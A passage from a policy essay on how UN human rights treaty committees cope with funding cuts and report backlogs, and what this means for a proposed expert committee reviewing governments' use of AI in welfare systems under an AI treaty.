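A funding shortage can easily stop expert review. In 2025 the UN was short of cash, and six of its committees had to cancel one of their three annual sessions. This postponed at least 35 country reviews, according to the *Public Statement by Civil Society Organisations* (2025) from IMADR, an anti-racism network. The committees as a group had no say in the cancellations, although their treaties still obliged them to review countries' reports.

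Preeti Saran, who chairs the Committee on Economic, Social and Cultural Rights, told governments in February 2026 that over 30 per cent of meeting time had been lost the year before. Governments were also submitting fewer reports, according to UN Geneva's summary (2026). Each problem can make the other worse. A ministry that expects its report to go unread for years has little reason to finish it on time, and late reports make it easier to argue that the committee needs fewer meetings.

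Besides the shortage of cash, low budgets were also a cause. In 2014 the General Assembly adopted a formula for calculating how much meeting time and staff the committees need, but their funding has stayed below that level. ISHR's *At a crossroads* (2026), a joint submission by human rights organisations, attributes this to political pressure from states. These organisations depend on the committees and are unlikely to be neutral, but states do have the incentive they describe, since a government that dislikes being reviewed can vote for a smaller budget without criticising a finding.

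According to ISHR, the chair of one committee reported that its meeting time had fallen from 20 days to 12. The committee had a backlog of 54 reports, a delay of nearly five years, and more than 30 countries had never had a first review. Those figures imply about 11 reviews a year. If that was the pace with 20 days of meetings, the committee could do six or seven a year with 12, and clearing the backlog would take about eight years even if no new reports arrived.

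Some committees have found ways to work with less meeting time. One met online after losing its August 2025 session and relied on UN volunteers to interpret, according to the United Nations' *Annual Meeting of Chairpersons of the Human Rights Treaty Bodies*. In March 2026 the Committee on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities tried a faster procedure for the first reports of the poorest countries and small island states, scheduling its meeting with each government as soon as that government's report arrived. These measures are sensible, but they cannot make up for the loss of two-fifths of a committee's meeting time.

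An AI committee would be particularly vulnerable, because after a five-year wait a report on fraud software would probably describe a product the office no longer uses. The Parties could protect the committee by agreeing on several years of funding at once, according to a fixed scale, and letting it keep a reserve. Without secure public money, it would also be tempted to accept help from technology companies, which can easily afford it.

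### Is the work worth its cost?

The committee itself need not be very expensive. If it cost €4 million a year and 40 Parties shared the bill equally, each would pay €100,000. A long reporting form would cost each Party more than that in ministry staff time, and charities would have to pay for their own shadow reports.

In a country whose oversight body has two employees, national inspectors would probably achieve more with the same money, since a third could start examining the welfare office's records right away. But national inspectors usually cannot declare that the law itself falls short of the treaty. International reviewers can, and they can also tell a parliament that its inspectorate is too small, which is awkward for the inspectors to say themselves.

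The sums support choosing a small committee with good data over a large one that holds many meetings, and funding statisticians before travel. The evidence from Creamer and Simmons gives some reason to expect a benefit, but it can't be used to calculate how much improvement €4 million would buy.

### One more report to write

A ministry in an EU country may already answer to a data protection authority, the regulators under the AI Act and several UN committees. Another questionnaire could take staff away from fixing its software. Officials might also copy old answers from one form to the next.

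The UN committees have been trying to lighten this burden for years. Under their simplified procedure, a committee sends its questions first, and the government's answers count as its report. Child Rights Connect's *38th Annual Meeting of Chairpersons of Human Rights Treaty Bodies* asks every committee to use this method by default. According to a 2024 United Nations report, the chairs also discussed a predictable calendar in 2023, with reviews every eight years. Eight years between reviews would be far too long for AI, but the simplified procedure would work well. A committee could accept what a government had already told other bodies and ask only for what was missing, such as error rates.

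The UN committees can already examine discrimination and access to social security, whether the decision comes from software or a clerk, and they should ask about AI. A sceptic could even argue that this makes a new committee unnecessary. In practice, though, committees that have lost almost a third of their meeting time cannot take on fraud-detection systems in dozens of countries, and they were not set up to analyse software logs.

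### Who gave the experts their authority?

Voters did not choose the experts and cannot remove them, so a government may object that a dozen strangers should not decide how its elected parliament runs the welfare system. Employers' representatives at the ILO made a related complaint when its experts interpreted a treaty in ways that its drafters had not voted on.

Zyberi and Salama (2023), in *The Influence of Politics*, acknowledge that states disagree about what human rights norms mean and how far the committees' authority extends. But they find that governments sometimes take such positions mainly to serve political interests, using them to bypass their obligations or weaken the committees. Outsiders can't easily distinguish sincere disagreement from political interest, but one useful sign is whether a government disputes a committee's authority only after receiving a bad report.

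The best reply is that an expert committee usually has no power to override anyone. Elected politicians joined the treaty, and they remain free to reject a recommendation and explain why. A committee that publishes error rates may even strengthen democracy by giving voters figures they would otherwise lack when judging a welfare minister. This reply is weaker for bodies with more power, and it would not cover a technical body that could lower legal limits overnight, as one of the proposed treaties on advanced AI would allow.

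*AI Global Governance* (Canales, McDonald and Barber, 2024) assessed 17 international institutions as possible models for governing AI and placed the UN human rights committees among those that hold states to account. It recommends starting with research, risk monitoring and coordination, and building more agreement before setting up the other functions. Governments have since created a UN panel to assess the research. But the AI convention's signatories have also accepted the idea of binding duties, so those that ratify it have little basis for claiming that nobody has agreed to be held to account.

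The Parties could use the committee's mandate to answer much of the objection. The mandate should state whether the experts may interpret the treaty and that their conclusions are advisory. It should also require each report to go to the national parliament, where elected members can question the minister. The Istanbul Convention requires governments to submit GREVIO's reports to parliament, and an AI treaty could add a deadline for the government to reply there in public.
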